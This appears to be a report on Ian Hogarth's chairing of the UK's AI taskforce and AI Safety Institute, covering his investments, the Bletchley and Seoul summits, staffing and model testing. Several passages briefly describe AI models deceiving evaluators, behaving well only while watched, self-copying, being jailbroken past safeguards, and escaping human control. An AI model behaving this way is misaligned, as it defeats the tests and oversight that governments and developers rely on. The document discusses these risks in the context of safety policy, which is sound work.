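Open models also offered a way to avoid relying on American companies. Stowell's last question was whether Britain would ever have a sovereign language model. Hogarth said it was unclear whether spending $100 million to train one was a better use of taxpayers' money than adapting an older open model. He saw no deadline for the decision and thought computing power for AI was more urgent. The House of Lords committee's final report, *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), also took neither side and recommended a combination of open and closed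 technologies.

### Conflicts of interest

Stowell asked how the government was managing Hogarth's investments. He said that he and Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, had gone through every one and agreed on measures such as selling shares. He saw "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and giving up valuable holdings to do it. Stowell thanked him but thought that publishing the details would protect him. Hogarth welcomed the scrutiny but wanted publication to wait until the sales were complete.

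She wrote to Munby ten days later. Munby (2023) replied in October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. In its final report, the committee found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in policy. But it thought the public had been told too little, and recommended that people in such posts confirm within six months of being appointed that the measures were complete.

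The UK government first published a declaration of Hogarth's interests on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he took the job. He had held shares in four companies directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He had sold the first three, along with his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that was not in scope. He had arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. Neither man mentioned at the hearing that Hogarth had invested in Brooks's employer, Stability AI, although Hogarth had told the committee that he had invested in "some of these companies". His criticism of Stability AI's business motives gives little reason to think he was trying to help the company.

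He sold the shares at their June 2023 prices, whatever they were worth at the time of sale, so nothing he did as chair could increase what he received. According to the UK government, he also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the Institute's scope. He could still have an indirect interest in such companies as a minority passive investor in a fund. These restrictions are substantial, and publishing them sooner would have answered most of Stowell's concerns.

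## Talks and interviews from November 2023 to 2025

Hogarth had told the Lords that the state needed its own AI experts. In his later talks and reports, he said these experts would measure how dangerous AI was, and ministers would use the results to decide whether and how to regulate it. He called this approach "empiricism".

### The Bletchley Park summit

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Just before it began, Hogarth posted a thread about the taskforce's work. *On the UK Summit*, a long review of the event, includes much of the thread. Hogarth wrote that his team would give ten-minute demonstrations on the first day on four areas of risk: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. He thought no government had ever presented the risks of frontier AI so compellingly.

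Loss of human control was the danger he had feared most in the essay, and it had been largely missing from his press interviews that summer. But he didn't say how likely it was, and the posts in the review don't mention extinction. His one forecast, which covered only the next eight months, was that in the first half of 2024 a handful of companies would finish training models that could bring "another significant jump in capabilities".

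The reviewer thought the thread revealed little because it was "good diplomatic talk" that would have been the right move in any case. This is a good reason to be cautious about much of what Hogarth said in office, since a chair who expected a catastrophe and one who thought it very unlikely could both have asked for better evidence.

The government launched the AI Safety Institute during the summit, and Hogarth agreed to stay on as chair, according to the IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), he called Bletchley "a major success". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration on AI risk, and nine leading companies had agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the reviewer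 was disappointed that it left out existential risk.

Hogarth also quoted a compliment from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about extinction risk. LeCun hoped the Institute would bring "hard data" to a field full of "wild speculations". Measurement appealed both to sceptics and to people worried about extinction risk because each group expected the results to support its view. That helped Hogarth build a coalition, but it also delayed the argument about what the government should do if the results were bad.

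### Staff and alignment research

According to the same progress report, dated 5 February 2024, the Institute's technical team had 23 researchers, up from ten the previous September. Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 by the end of 2024.

By May he had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which he wrote just before the next summit, in Seoul. The team had added about seven in 15 weeks, and at that rate would have reached about 45 by the end of the year, a little short of his target. It had roughly 100 technical experts by March 2026, according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*.

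Hogarth preferred to count his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 50 in September 2023 to 150 at the end of October and 168 in January. If the last figure covers the same 23 people, they had about seven years each, which is a lot for such a young field. Hiring senior people raises the total quickly, but the total doesn't show how much of their work concerned alignment.

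David Krueger, an alignment researcher who had helped set up the taskforce, went back to academia. Geoffrey Irving, who had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, joined as a research director. Hogarth recalled that the previous July a potential recruit had doubted that the government would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

Irving is best known for "debate", a proposed method for aligning AI systems that are more capable than people. Two systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. The hope is that a person who couldn't work out the answer alone can still notice when one side exposes a flaw in the other's argument. Debate is alignment research in the narrow sense, whereas most of the Institute's early work was testing.

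In February, Hogarth divided the testing into four parts:

- **Misuse:** whether a model makes chemical, biological or cyber attacks much easier.
- **Societal impacts:** how AI affects individuals and society, including the people who interact with it.
- **Autonomous systems:** whether a model can copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful models.
- **Safeguards:** how well a model's protections hold up against someone trying to get round them.

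The third part comes closest to the extinction risk in the essay, because a model that can build better models could begin the kind of self-improvement Hogarth had worried about before he took office. He also promised "foundational AI safety research", but said its purpose was to develop more tools for measuring systems and their risks.

The Institute later paid for alignment research directly. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million, including money from outside partners, for work on keeping advanced AI systems under control. The project was much closer to what Hogarth had asked for in the essay than the misuse tests were, though its funding was small compared with the taskforce's initial budget.

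### The Fortune panel

Hogarth gave his fullest explanation of empiricism on a panel at Fortune Brainstorm AI London, a business conference, in spring 2024. The other panellists were Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, an AI safety company in which Hogarth had invested, and Balbir Bakhshi, chief risk officer of the London Stock Exchange Group. Fortune published an automatic transcript that garbles several names, so quotations from it may not be exact.

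May Habib, the moderator, asked how Britain's "pro-innovation stance" compared with European and American policy. Hogarth said the Prime Minister was a techno-optimist who had set up a research team inside government. The team would assess how serious each risk was and pass its findings to policymakers so they could decide "how and when" to regulate. Britain had not yet regulated, while the European Union, with its AI Act, and the United States, with President Biden's executive order, had moved towards regulation earlier.

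His main example was software. AI that writes code faster would let people build many useful things, and he compared first using more powerful programming languages to having a superpower. But, as he had told TIME the year before, the same ability could help attackers. The Institute was therefore working with GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre to find out how much a model helped an attacker.

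Cyberattacks suit this approach because researchers can run a comparison. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung described how some volunteers, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt potentially harmful tasks with a model's help. The Institute's researchers then measure whether AI made them more successful, much as a medical trial measures the effect of a drug. The Institute also asks each model hundreds of automated questions and has experts on particular threats test it by hand.

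Leahy's concern was much harder to test. He argued that it is easier to build an intelligent system than one that does what people want. He said the leading companies all aimed to build systems better than people at everything, including business, science and politics, but nobody knew how to control such a system. He asked the audience to think seriously about what would happen if the companies succeeded.

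He was also unimpressed by techno-optimism, which he said was no replacement for humanism. He thought that better technology would raise share prices, but that it was hard to say whether it would make the world better for people. Conjecture worked on a smaller problem he called "boundedness", which means finding out what a system will never do. It trained language models on very precise tasks that imitate human reasoning, so that people could follow each step. Leahy said this was not a full solution.

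His argument exposes a gap in the measure-first approach. An experiment can show that a model is able to help a hacker, but failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Irving later accepted this limit, saying the science of evaluations was "not strong enough" to rule out every risk, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). A test might also come too late if a system could escape control the first time anyone ran it.

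Leahy's case also has a gap. Nobody can yet control a system smarter than people, but that doesn't show how soon one will exist or which rule would prevent a disaster. He also called the AI of the day "super unreliable" and thought it was less reliable than people at almost everything except writing fiction for fun. If abilities grow gradually from there, tests could give governments a warning in time. The disagreement depends largely on whether danger will show up in weaker models first, which neither man discussed on the panel.

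### Deceptiveness and guardrails

Habib then asked each panellist for one or two "guardrails", and asked Hogarth what the British government should insist on. Hogarth began with what he called the easy answer, which was understanding whether large models made existing threats to national security worse. He added that the Institute was still "quite early" in building up evidence.

In his second answer, he said people should look out for "something like deceptiveness" in models, and that this was a broader concern than national security. He didn't elaborate, but deceptiveness matters a great deal for his own approach, because a model that can recognise a test and behave well only while researchers are watching would make their measurements misleading. The taskforce had already agreed to work with Apollo Research, a safety organisation that looks for "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears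 to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

Hogarth named two things to look for but no rule that a company would have to follow if the Institute found them, so neither answer was really a guardrail. This is consistent with measuring before setting rules, since he thought the evidence was still thin.

Leahy did want government to set guardrails against AI's risks to society. He compared AI developers with oil companies, which he didn't expect to solve climate change by themselves. He thought governments had to stop those companies from causing it, or at least make them pay for the damage.

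Bakhshi described a third approach, in which the London Stock Exchange Group largely regulated itself. A committee reviewed each proposed use of AI, and the company updated its principles when new laws or standards appeared. It tested its language models by having human reviewers and another model evaluate their answers. Self-regulation is sensible for a company that would lose customers or face lawsuits if its AI gave them false information. It works less well when most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the company, so Leahy's comparison with pollution is apt.

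### Agents and the Seoul summit

By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Institute had tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. Hogarth reported this in the fourth progress report, along with the release of Inspect, free software that lets anyone run such tests.

He set out the government's reasons for waiting to regulate under the heading "Optimism and empiricism". One was that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation" in a fast-moving field. He presented this as part of the Prime Minister's strategy, so it is weaker evidence of his own opinion than his remarks on the panel. The jailbreak finding shows the downside of waiting, since the Institute still couldn't make companies fix weak safeguards.

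Hogarth was most concerned about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. A chatbot might give a criminal dangerous information, much as an uncensored search engine could, but an agent might also help the criminal act on it at a speed or scale that would otherwise be impossible. He thought agents could improve so much that he was unsure what they would be able to do by the end of 2025. He was warning about the next 18 months, not estimating when AGI would arrive.

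He was right to pay attention to this. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, told a parliamentary committee that November 2026 had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The count doesn't show how much AI helped the attackers, but it suggests that many of them found it useful.

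Hogarth also wrote that testing models was not enough, because many risks depend on how people use them. The Institute was therefore starting a programme to make society more resilient. Better defences work against any company's model, including one the Institute has never been allowed to test.

### The conversation with David Singleton

Hogarth also spoke with David Singleton, chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. The undated listing for Stripe's *London AI Day* described him as a partner at Plural and did not mention the Institute. A video of their conversation, probably at this event, went online on 22 May 2024. A machine-written summary of the video uses Hogarth's 2023 title, so the conversation may have taken place well before the video was posted.

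According to that summary, they discussed AGI, regulation aimed at the largest companies, and giving more weight to experts whose past predictions were accurate. The summary is too brief to establish what Hogarth thought about AGI. Rules for only the largest companies would fit his evidence to the Lords, since few others could afford to train a frontier model. Judging experts by their record makes sense for forecasts that people can soon check, such as what next year's models will do, but it is much less useful for extinction, because nobody can have a record of predicting that correctly.

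### Access to models

The "deep model access" that Hogarth announced in 2023 did not include the models' weights. TIME reported in January 2025 that the government had asked for the weights but the companies had refused. Officials then decided that they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

They still worried that the companies might watch the tests and train their models to pass them. As a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of the Institute's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

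By then the Institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was a substantial achievement for a body that relied on companies' consent. But it often kept its results private and didn't disclose whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests had made any model safer.

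The Institute was also working on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation. These would fill the largest gap in Hogarth's remarks on the Fortune panel by setting in advance which results required action. The thresholds would still need legal backing. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI companies, but it had not yet brought a bill to Parliament.

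Hogarth told TIME that AI safety work was "a global public good", and that it would not work for any company or country "to try to go it alone". A public good benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so each country is tempted to leave the expense to others. On this view, Britain was paying more than its share, with around ten times the budget of the American institute. His remark also fits the essay's argument that one careful company cannot stop a race. He didn't say what other countries should be obliged to do.

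### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Hogarth said in the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the Institute's "focus from the start has been on security". He welcomed a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

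His claim is mostly right, since cyber and biological attacks had been priorities from the beginning. But it leaves out the Institute's work on societal impacts. A year earlier he had listed this as one of the four parts of its testing, and had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead it. The government now announced that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Kyle insisted that its work "won't change".

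The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. He feared that the narrower approach would neglect a range of harms. Security is a reasonable priority for a team with access to the intelligence agencies, but bias is no less important, and somebody else would have to work on it.

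The announcement did not mention loss of human control. This is weak evidence that the Institute no longer cared about it, because a notice about crime and national security was an unlikely place to discuss superintelligence. Hogarth's comments to TIME and on the renaming are only a few sentences long, and he may have spoken more freely elsewhere in 2025, so these comments don't establish whether he had become more or less worried about extinction.

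### Measuring first in late 2026

By late 2026 the Institute's own leaders were giving the government strong reasons to go beyond measurement. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times reported that they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham responded in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) by calling for an international agreement that would keep AI under human control, make developers report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. For now, he was still asking companies to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September the White House had asked American companies to withhold new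 models from the Institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that British access resumed only after 17 days. A law could oblige companies to share their models with British testers, but it might not prevail against a request from Washington. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) therefore wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure global guardrails, and argues that it needs both the United States and China on board.
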